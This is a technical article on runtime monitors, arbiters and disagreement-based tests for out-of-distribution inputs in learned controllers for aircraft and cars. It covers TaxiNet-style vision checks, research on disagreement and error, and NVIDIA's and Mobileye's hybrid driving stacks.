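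The monitors are also not fully independent. The GPS and inertial monitors accumulate errors. In one minute, a velocity error of 0.05 metres per second adds up to a position error of 3 metres, and an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared to one of 18 metres. The design therefore resets the GPS position from the computer-vision estimate, and starts the inertial monitor from whichever of those two estimates is better. If the vision monitor mistakes a side marking for the centreline and reports high confidence, its error can spread to both of the others. The team proved the selector's logic correct, but such a proof doesn't cover a sensor that reports a wrong value with high confidence.

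DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports tests by Collins, Berkeley and other partners in simulation and on a small aircraft. The combined safety tools detected when the camera feed was noisy or obscured and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA gives no detection rates.

### Two positions and their error ranges

Suppose p is the aircraft's true cross-track error. Two networks using the same camera estimate it as p + c + a and p + c + b, where c is the error they share through the image, and a and b are their individual errors. The difference between the estimates is a − b, so even a shared error of 5 metres would not affect the comparison. A GPS receiver doesn't share c, so comparing its estimate with either network's leaves c in the difference.

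Both sensors have some error, so the tolerance has to depend on their accuracy. Suppose the camera estimate is 0.2 metres right of the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the GPS estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. The ranges below extend two standard deviations either way.

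| GPS estimate | GPS range | Camera range | Difference | In standard deviations | Chance with healthy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | −0.1 to 1.5 m | −0.4 to 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 | 32% |
| 1.3 m | 0.5 to 2.1 m | −0.4 to 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 1.7 m | 0.9 to 2.5 m | −0.4 to 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 | 0.27% |

The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the errors follow a normal distribution. In the middle row, the difference is suspicious even though the ranges overlap. The difference in the bottom row can still occur without a fault. At 25 comparisons per second with independent errors, healthy sensors would differ that much about once every 15 seconds. Requiring the difference to persist briefly would avoid most of these false alarms.

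The pattern of the differences over time helps to identify the fault.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent offset | A camera knocked out of line, a wrong runway map, or a network that follows a side marking | Does the offset match the distance to another painted line? |
| Growing noise around zero | Fading light, rain, a dirty lens or weak satellite reception | Which sensor's readings have become more scattered? |
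| Sudden jump | A shadow, a runway crossing, or a GPS signal reflected off a building | Which estimate moved further than the aircraft could? |
| Steady drift | Accumulated error in the inertial or GPS monitor | Does a fresh position fix remove it? |

Averaging makes a small offset easier to detect. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 comparisons reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 0.5 to 0.1 metres, so a lasting offset of 0.5 metres is five standard deviations from zero instead of one. Averaging helps less when GPS errors vary slowly, because they don't average out within a second.

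A sudden jump is often the easiest kind of disagreement to trace to one sensor. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft can move at most 20 centimetres between images, so if the camera estimate jumps by 3 metres while the GPS estimate barely changes, the jump almost certainly doesn't reflect real movement. The camera estimate may have just recovered from an earlier error, though, so the arbiter still shouldn't assume that the GPS was right all along. A persistent offset doesn't show which sensor to trust, so slowing down is safer than picking one.

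### Newer monitors for landing

TaxiNet's networks and monitors are several years old, and more recent work has concentrated on landing. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) check a network against the known shape of the runway. They adapted their method from GPS receivers, which use extra satellites to find a faulty signal.

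The network locates the runway's four corners in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It then adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by its expected variance. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, so two are left over for the check. If the uncertainties are accurate, the chance that the total exceeds s is e^(−s/2), so a limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm per thousand images.

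In one typical failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits three-dimensional corners so far out of place, so the mismatch was large. When Valentin and colleagues artificially introduced errors of this size, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. But they tested only this kind of error, and a smaller one would be harder to detect.

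The check also fails if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated. A slightly tilted camera, for example, shifts all four corners in nearly the same way, and a slightly different aircraft orientation would produce almost the same shift. An inertial sensor that measures the orientation separately could expose the fault.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in an image. The first uses separate position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the normal approach path. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edge count, and the third looks for unusual activity inside the network.

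By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught 48% of those errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that so many rejections make the system unfit for safety-critical use.

They also degraded the images artificially. The percentages below, calculated from their results, are for the monitor that checks the image's appearance.

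| Images | Network wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 20% | 19% |
| Mild defocus | 24.6% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% | 94% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 100% | almost 100% |

The monitor detects fog and noise very well, but it hardly distinguishes images that lead the network to wrong estimates from those that don't. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected correct estimates more often than wrong ones.

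The monitor couldn't detect any of this degradation from the position and attitude data, because it used them only to check the approach path. An arbiter can use a separate sensor to detect a false picture only if it compares the sensor's measurement with what the network inferred from the picture. Here, it would have to use the aircraft's measured position to calculate where the runway should appear, then compare that with where the network found it.

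### Two frozen sensors against one

Voting among three sensors, like voting among three programs, works only while most of them are right. Two sensors failed together on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to *Hands across the sea* (2011), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, the crew lost control while demonstrating the aircraft's protection against flying at too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Above a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

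The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. The investigators' final report, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarises, found that nobody had shielded them properly when the aircraft was rinsed to remove dust. Water entered at least two sensors and later froze. FlightGlobal dates the rinsing to three days before the flight. The crew didn't know the sensors were blocked and carried out the low-speed test at a fairly low altitude. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* attributes the loss of the protection to the two blocked sensors.

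Suppose two sensors freeze at 4.0 and 4.2 degrees while the aircraft slows and the third correctly rises to 15. The two frozen sensors agree, so a majority rule rejects the only correct one. The computers then act on an angle of about 4 degrees and don't intervene as the wing approaches a stall. All three readings may have been close together before the aircraft slowed, so their earlier agreement was no evidence that the sensors could still move.

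A different kind of measurement offers better protection than a fourth sensor of the same kind, which could have taken in water during the same rinse. In steady flight with the wings level and little vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. If the nose points 12 degrees up while the aircraft holds its altitude, the angle of attack is about 12 degrees, so two sensors that agree on a reading of 4 degrees are both wrong.

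## Disagreement rates as a test for unfamiliar inputs

A single disagreement may come from one blurred frame. But if a learned controller and its reference start to disagree three times as often as usual, something has probably changed, such as the weather, the road markings or a sensor. An engineer can monitor this rate without knowing which commands were right, so it is an easy way to test for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the learned controller was trained on.

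### Counting disagreements in a window

Suppose the two controllers normally disagree on 2% of decisions. A window of 500 decisions then contains 10 disagreements on average. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.1. An engineer sets an alarm to sound when a window contains more than 20 disagreements, roughly three standard deviations above the average. At the normal disagreement rate, the alarm sounds in about one window in 700. If the rate rises to 6%, the average count becomes 30 and the alarm sounds in about 97% of windows.

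At 20 decisions per second, a window lasts 25 seconds, so a false alarm occurs about every five hours. The test is much weaker against small changes, and a rise to 3% sets off the alarm in only about 8% of windows. A window of 5,000 decisions, with the alarm set to go off above 130 disagreements, would catch that rise about 95% of the time, but it takes over four minutes to fill.

But successive video frames aren't independent. A low sun that confuses one controller usually does so for a second or more. Suppose all disagreements come in bursts of 20 consecutive frames that start at random, and the overall rate is still 2%. A window of 500 frames then contains half a burst on average, and two bursts are enough to set off the alarm.

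| | Independent decisions | Bursts of 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the count at a 2% rate | 3.1 | 14 |
| Windows with a false alarm at a 2% rate | 0.14% | 9% |
| Windows with an alarm at a 6% rate | 97% | 44% |

The 500 frames carry only about as much information as 25 independent decisions. Counting each burst as one event corrects the calculation, but reaching the same certainty then takes about 20 times as much driving. Robotics researchers often treat a whole run as the unit instead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, set a robot's alarm limit using one score per recorded run, because each step depends on the ones before it.

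### A running sum for slow drift

A lens that gets a little dirtier every day may never produce one alarming window. A cumulative-sum test catches such drift by carrying small excesses forward. If c_t is the number of disagreements in window t, the test keeps a running sum

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + c_t − k),

and sounds the alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count worth detecting. With k = 12.5 and h = 15, counts of 14, 16, 13, 17, 15 and 16 take the sum to 1.5, 5, 5.5, 10, 12.5 and 16. The alarm sounds in the sixth window, although no window came near 20 disagreements.

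At the normal rate of 2%, each window lowers the sum by 2.5 on average, so it stays near zero. At 3%, each window raises it by 2.5 on average, and the alarm sounds after about seven windows, or just under three minutes. The fixed limit of 20 would take about 12 windows on average. If decisions are independent, the running sum also gives fewer false alarms, roughly one in 3,000 windows. It is slower than the fixed limit to catch a large jump. If the sum starts at zero, a rise to 6% triggers the alarm within one window only about two thirds of the time, so an engineer can run both tests.

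The normal disagreement rate has to come from a fixed period. If software recalculates it every week, the effect of a lens slowly getting dirty becomes part of the normal rate. Bursts of disagreement also distort the running sum, for the same reason as before.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay, but its test tracks the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Disagreement is only a proxy for error, so its usefulness depends on how closely it tracks error.

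### When disagreement equals error

The main results on this question are from 2021 and 2022 and concern image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same labelled images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. On new images, the share on which the two networks disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong.

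This is surprising because two networks with the same error rate ε could disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0, if they make identical errors, to 2ε, if their errors never coincide. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of the images and disagreed on 30.7%. Networks that also had separate training images were wrong on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. The two image classifiers that Fridman and colleagues compared also roughly fit the pattern, disagreeing slightly less often than either was wrong.

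Let h and h′ be networks from two random training runs, X an input and Y its correct label. Jiang and colleagues proved that, averaged over training runs,

P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that when a share q of the runs chooses some category, that category is correct for a share q of such inputs.

The proof for two categories, A and B, starts with all the inputs for which a share q of the runs answers A. Two random runs give different answers with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Because of calibration, A is the correct label for a share q of these inputs, so the correct label in effect behaves like the answer of one more training run. The probability that A is correct and a random run answers B is q(1 − q), and the probability that B is correct and the run answers A is (1 − q)q. The run is therefore wrong with probability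 2q(1 − q), which equals the disagreement rate. For q = 0.9, both are 18%.

If calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ by at most the calibration error. This bound was loose in the CIFAR-10 test, at about 10 percentage points when the actual gap was 3. The theorem also concerns averages over many runs, so it doesn't fully explain why a single pair of runs worked so well.

Calibration may fail on unfamiliar inputs, just when an engineer monitoring safety needs the estimate. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using both its own test images and a shifted collection called CINIC-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse overall on the shifted images. Checking calibration also requires correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly, a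 circularity that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

The empirical link between disagreement and error held up better than the theory. Kirsch and Gal still found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one kind of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were then trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

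### Agreement under shifted data

Disagreement can also help to estimate accuracy without equalling the error rate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. On many of them, a network's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on shifted data along a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

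Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Finding a and b this way requires labels for the shifted data. But Baek and colleagues noticed that the agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. So one can fit a and b to the agreement rates, then insert a network's known accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the shifted data.

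For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is about one percentage point too high.

The table shows results for a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with the others. R² measures how well a line fits the agreement rates, where 1 is a perfect fit.

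| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10.2, a new set of similar photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

The method does poorly on the wildlife and tissue images, but an engineer can see the bad fit without any labels and distrust the estimate. CIFAR-10.2 shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Treating disagreement as the error rate was less accurate on all five, missing by 9.0 points on the satellite images.

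Later work has both supported the approach and narrowed its scope. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used agreement to rank image models for blood cells after a change in how the images were taken. The agreement-based estimates correlated at 0.88 with the models' true F1 scores, compared with 0.27 for accuracy on the original images. The comparison kept the cell types in balanced proportions, and nobody has shown that the method works when those proportions change, as they do between patients. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that researchers validated disagreement estimators mainly on independent images and texts. In linked data, a shift in one item also affects its neighbours. Consecutive frames of driving video are also linked.

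### Monitors that provoke disagreement

Waiting for two models to disagree can take a lot of data. Newer monitors try to find a version of the deployed model that remains accurate but gives different answers from the original on a small batch of new inputs. This is difficult when the inputs are familiar, because accurate versions give mostly the same answers. Accurate versions can differ freely on unfamiliar inputs, since the training data doesn't determine the answers there.

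Detectron, from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, is the model for this family. Given a deployed classifier f, it works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the training data and to contradict f on the new batch.
2. Train further classifiers to contradict f on the items where the earlier ones still agreed with it.
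3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one classifier contradicted f.
4. Repeat the procedure on a batch of familiar data that f didn't train on, and sound the alarm if the share for the new batch is significantly higher.

The training loss is the usual penalty for errors on the training data plus λ times a penalty for agreeing with f on the new batch. For a batch of m items, λ is 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing with f on the entire batch then reduces the loss slightly less than classifying one more training example correctly, so the classifiers disagree with f only where doing so adds no errors on the training data. If f classifies mirrored images well because its training data included them, a batch of mirrored images should not raise an alarm.

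Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if both batches come from the same source and the classifier has seen neither, the chance of more disagreements on the new batch is at most ½(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ), where n is the number of items in each. For n = 10 that is 41%, so a higher probability would show that the sources differ. The theorem doesn't directly cover the practical test, which trains on all the new items because holding some back from a batch of ten would leave too few.

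The newest version, CALD, monitors models that classify rows in a table after reading labelled examples as a prompt. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the last part of such a model to contradict its own answers on a new batch while still correctly classifying a small labelled set of familiar examples, called the anchor. These two aims conflict when the new inputs are familiar, which keeps the loss on the anchor high, but hardly interfere when the inputs are unfamiliar. CALD therefore signals a shift when the final anchor loss is unusually low.

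On 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts, and it was much less prone to false alarms over harmless ones. Setting the alarm limit from K familiar batches at a nominal false-alarm rate α guarantees a true rate of at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. This guarantee doesn't cover the main comparison, because the researchers used known shifted data to help choose its learning rates. The condition of their detection theorem failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it, although the mechanism behind the proof appeared on nine.

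*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that avoids retraining after deployment. D3M gives the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible outputs. It draws many sets of answers for a batch, finds the set that disagrees most with the network's average answers, and compares that disagreement rate with the rates from familiar batches. Unlike Detectron, it needs no training data on the device.

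The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each monitor detected in batches of 10, 20 and 50 items, with the false-alarm level set at 10%.

| Data | Monitor | 10 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a new set of similar photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
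| Tissue images from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Ten tissue images are nearly enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, but 50 heart patients are not. D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points at 20 patients. The D3M paper acknowledges this weakness.

D3M also had to avoid false alarms. In one test, a network predicted from hospital records whether patients would die within 14 days. It trained on data from before 2018, and its performance barely dropped in later years, when D3M raised few alarms. When the network trained only on adults aged 18 to 52 and was then given the records of older patients, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

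A 10% false-alarm rate may suit a hospital that checks a batch occasionally, but a car that tested every 50 frames at 20 frames per second would run 1,440 tests an hour and raise about 144 false alarms.

### With a fixed program on one side

The window and running-sum tests work with any pair of controllers, including a network and a rule-based reference, because they need only a stable rate of disagreement in normal operation. The theorem about twin networks doesn't carry over, because its proof treats both networks as random draws from one training process, and a hand-written program is not such a draw. The agreement line also no longer matches the accuracy line; Baek and colleagues found that the two differ for other kinds of model, such as random forests and linear classifiers. All these results concern classifiers, so a steering angle would first have to be converted into a category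 such as left, straight or right.

A simpler relationship does survive. Under exact matching, the disagreement rate d still limits the difference between the two error rates, as it did for the programs of the 1980s. If only one output is correct for each input, the two error rates must also add up to at least d, because two outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong. With e_L and e_R as the error rates of the learned controller and the reference, this gives

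d − e_R ≤ e_L ≤ d + e_R.

If the reference is wrong on 1% of decisions and the network disagrees with it on 6%, the network is wrong on 5 to 7%. When the reference is good, this bound is more useful than the theorem about twins because it needs no calibration. However, it requires the reference's error rate in the new conditions, which is usually unknown.

The reference has the advantage that it didn't learn from the network's training data, so a gap in that data doesn't cause errors in both. Two training runs of the same network may both mistake an unfamiliar marking for a lane line, which keeps their disagreement low. A reference that ignores such markings would disagree with the network and reveal the mistake.

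But the reference can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network is normally wrong on 1.5% of decisions and its reference on 0.5%, never on the same decision, so they disagree on 2%. Fog then raises both error rates to 10%, and they make the same error on 9% of decisions. Each is wrong alone on another 1%, so the disagreement rate is still 2%, and neither the window test nor the running sum detects anything. Now suppose road workers repaint the lines in a colour that the rules don't cover. The reference's error rate rises to 6% while the network drives as well as before, and the disagreement rate can reach 7.5%. The resulting alarm reflects a real change in the inputs, but one that affects only the rules.

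Engineers can partly separate these cases by also comparing saved copies of the network with each other. Baek and colleagues showed that copies from different stages of a single training run can replace independently trained networks, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. If the copies start to disagree with each other as well as with the reference, the inputs are probably unfamiliar to the network. If only the reference disagrees, its rules are the more likely cause. This is only a clue, because copies of one network can learn the same error, as members of an ensemble do.

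### Unfamiliar inputs can be safe

A more basic objection is that an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a small network that balances a pole on a simulated cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright, and in those cases an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have stopped a working machine.

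One proposed method predicts safety violations directly. A network uses the last five steps of a vehicle's motion to predict the next five. A formula then calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required minimum distance. An alarm sounds if this margin is below a buffer that allows for prediction errors.

The buffer adapts while the vehicle drives. Its size depends on a target failure rate δ_t, which changes at each step:

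δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest prediction was too optimistic by more than the buffer and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each such failure lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the buffer, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance at nine successes per failure, so in the long run about 10% of predictions exceed the buffer, whatever the inputs are. The method also saves cases with large errors and later trains additional predictors on them.

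The researchers ran two experiments in simulation. In the first, a model racing car used 21 laser rays to drive around a square of 1.5-metre-wide hallways and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. The researchers removed some of the rays or added noise. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track was tested with up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

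| Unfamiliar condition | Measure | No buffer | Adaptive buffer | Buffer and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser rays missing | Recall | 48% | 56% | 94% |
| | Precision | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the laser readings | Recall | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| | Precision | 97% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | Recall | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| | Precision | 71% | 54% | 59% |

The full method gave an average warning of 4.75 to 4.93 steps, out of a possible five. But the last column shows performance after extra training on cases from the same condition, so the condition was no longer entirely new. With five rays missing and no extra training, the monitor missed 44% of violations. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. A real car has to estimate these with its sensors, so degraded perception would affect the monitor as well as the controller.

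Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also predict collisions directly, and cite a survey's warning that even familiar inputs can be dangerous. Their monitor reads the internal signals of a driving network and compares its planned path with the paths it predicts for other road users. In a simulator of dangerous situations, braking whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut one network's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. When the monitor was set to catch half of all collisions in the simulator, 95% of its alarms were correct, but about half of the test samples led to a collision. On ordinary recorded driving, where collisions are rarer, 46.5 to 63.1% of its alarms were correct when it caught the same share of collisions, depending on the driving network.

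Seo and colleagues argue that robots should avoid unfamiliar situations. Their robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after each action. In a simple example, a simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. For a path into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a safety check based on the prediction would have approved the path. Seo and colleagues therefore count a situation as a failure if an ensemble of predictors disagrees too much about what comes next, and their filter steers the robot away from such situations.

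This is a serious problem for any monitor that predicts safety with a learned model, because the model may be wrong on the same inputs as the controller. Lin and colleagues' adaptive buffer helps only after some predictions have failed. Avoiding everything unfamiliar is safer where the first mistake could be fatal, but it also stops machines that would have operated safely.

Measuring disagreement with a rule-based controller avoids part of the objection. If gravity changes and both controllers still push the cart the same way, no alarm sounds, however unusual the situation. But the disagreement rate responds too slowly to prevent a collision, because even the short window above takes 25 seconds to fill. It is better suited to decisions that can wait a few minutes or days, such as withdrawing a network from a snowy region or sending a car to have its camera cleaned.

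## Learned and classical driving software side by side in production cars

A car in traffic has to choose a path many times a second, and carmakers increasingly let a learned program and a hand-written one share that choice. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, a partner at the consultancy PwC called such hybrids the mainstream of development, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), an event report from the online edition of Nikkei Business (日経ビジネス電子版). GM's *Compound AI* similarly describes the industry as adding structure back around end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a path.

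### NVIDIA's two stacks

The chip maker NVIDIA sells a hybrid of this kind, DRIVE AV, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes it as two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. One is an end-to-end network, and the other is a safety-certified classical stack that perceives the road and plans a path in separate steps. According to *Nvidia Drive AV software to support L2 driver assistance* (James, 2026), the network does the core driving, while the classical stack, built on NVIDIA's safety system Halos, adds redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it and remains the last fallback.

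The second stack is there because engineers can't check an end-to-end network part by part. When NVIDIA launched Halos in 2025, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, said that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". A classical stack can still include neural networks. NVIDIA's safety report describes a modular driving system that runs more than 20 of them and then scores a set of possible paths. If the CLA's classical stack works the same way, some of its perception is learned too, and it could make the same errors as the end-to-end network.

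NVIDIA's public descriptions fit at least three different arbiters:

- A confidence test. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system in circumstances where confidence is low, as TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) reports.
- A choice between two paths. At the September summit, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that each stack generates a path and an arbitration layer evaluates them and selects one in real time.
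- A set of checks. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the network with "independent safety checks", and Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails in Halos as deterministic, rule-based functions.

One system could contain all three, but each would decide differently on its own. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The network plans to drive around it and the classical stack plans to wait behind it, and both plans are safe. A set of checks would let the network proceed. An arbiter that chooses between the two paths would decide based on how it weighs progress against caution. A confidence test doesn't need the classical path until it has decided to switch. An agreement rule would reject the network's plan because the two paths differ.

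VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, which appears to be a machine-written summary of a video, gives the most specific but least reliable account of the selection. It describes a final module that picks whichever path best satisfies safety and comfort constraints.

NVIDIA also told S&P Global that its software contains tens of thousands of monitors. These check for errors and corrupted results, much as error-correcting memory does, rather than comparing two paths.

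### A better score is not agreement

Choosing the better-scored path can lead to the opposite decision from requiring the two paths to agree. In the invented cases below, an arbiter scores each path from 0 to 10. The agreement rule treats paths within half a metre of each other as agreeing, and otherwise follows the classical path.

| Case | Network's score | Classical score | Gap between paths | Better score selects | Agreement rule selects |
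|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good, different paths | 8 | 7 | 3 m | Network | Classical |
| Two bad, different paths | 3 | 2 | 3 m | Network | Classical |
| Two good, similar paths | 7 | 8 | 0.2 m | Classical | Network |
| Two bad, similar paths | 3 | 2 | 0.2 m | Network | Network |

The scoring arbiter sets no limit on how far apart the learned and classical paths can be, so it can fully use a network that drives better than the classical stack. This largely answers the objection that the learned controller adds nothing. Without that limit, however, the bound on the car's distance from the reference path no longer holds.

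Both arbiters also accept a bad path in the last row. A scoring arbiter can avoid this by rejecting both paths when they score below a set minimum, in which case the car stops or the driver takes over. NVIDIA's safety report describes similar responses (a handover to the driver if heavy rain affects the sensors, and a safe stop in significant danger) but doesn't tie them to a score.

A score is also only as reliable as the perception it is based on. If the arbiter relies on a stack that has missed a lorry, a path into the lorry can get a high score such as 9. It therefore matters a great deal whether the scores are based on perception from the classical stack, the network or a third source.

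NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published this, the scoring formula, any minimum score, or the rule for switching between stacks mid-manoeuvre. The switching rule matters when the scores are close. If one stack's path passes an obstacle on the left and the other's passes it on the right, an arbiter that always takes the higher score could alternate between them several times a second. Requiring the new path to beat the current one by a margin would prevent most of this switching.

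### Primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, which supplied the camera perception for the first Autopilot, has published more about its arbiter. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide presentation by its chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, starts with a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) and is following another vehicle. The readings from some of the sensors indicate a need for hard braking, and the readings from the others don't.

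Suppose each sensor misses one in 1,000 situations that require braking and calls for braking in one in 1,000 that don't. If their errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| The car brakes if | Missed braking, per million situations that require it | Needless braking, per million that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor calls for it (no others fitted) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any of the three calls for it | 0.001 | 2,997 |
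| At least two of the three call for it | 3 | 3 |
| All three call for it | 2,997 | 0.001 |

At the CES trade show in 2025, Shashua made the same point about the second row. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) reports that braking whenever any sensor signals a need to brake triples the chance of unnecessary braking. Only the majority rule greatly reduces both kinds of error.

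A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems that estimate the position of a lane will almost never give exactly the same answer. A tolerance helps only partly, since two safe ways around an obstacle would still count as a conflict. Mobileye's solution is Primary-Guardian-Fallback, or PGF:

1. The primary system predicts where the lane is.
2. The guardian judges whether that prediction is valid.
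3. If it is, the car uses the primary's prediction.
4. If not, the car uses the prediction of a third system, the fallback.

The guardian resembles ELEKTRA's safety bag in that it only has to output yes or no. The disagreement that matters is between the primary and the guardian. The scheme never compares the primary's output with the fallback's, so two correct but different outputs cause no alarm.

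Let p, g and f be the chances that the primary, guardian and fallback are wrong. If their errors are independent, the car ends up with a wrong answer in three ways. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability pg. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong too, with probability p(1 − g)f. Or the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability (1 − p)gf. The sum is

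pg + pf + gf − 2pgf,

which is exactly the error rate of a majority vote among three. In both schemes, the car is wrong only if at least two of the three systems are. With all three error rates equal to ε, this is about 3ε². Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours as an example. Treating each hour as one trial, the combined system would fail about once in 330,000 hours.

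This estimate assumes that the three systems fail independently. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such failures occur once in 100,000 hours, more than three times as often as independent failures coincide. Mobileye tries to reduce this risk by separating its perception into a camera-only subsystem and a lidar and radar subsystem. It calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it, which assumes that their errors are independent. That assumption is better justified for sensors that work on different physical principles than it was for the separately written programs in the 27-version experiment. But an object can be hard for both subsystems to detect, and the calculation then underestimates the chance of missing it.

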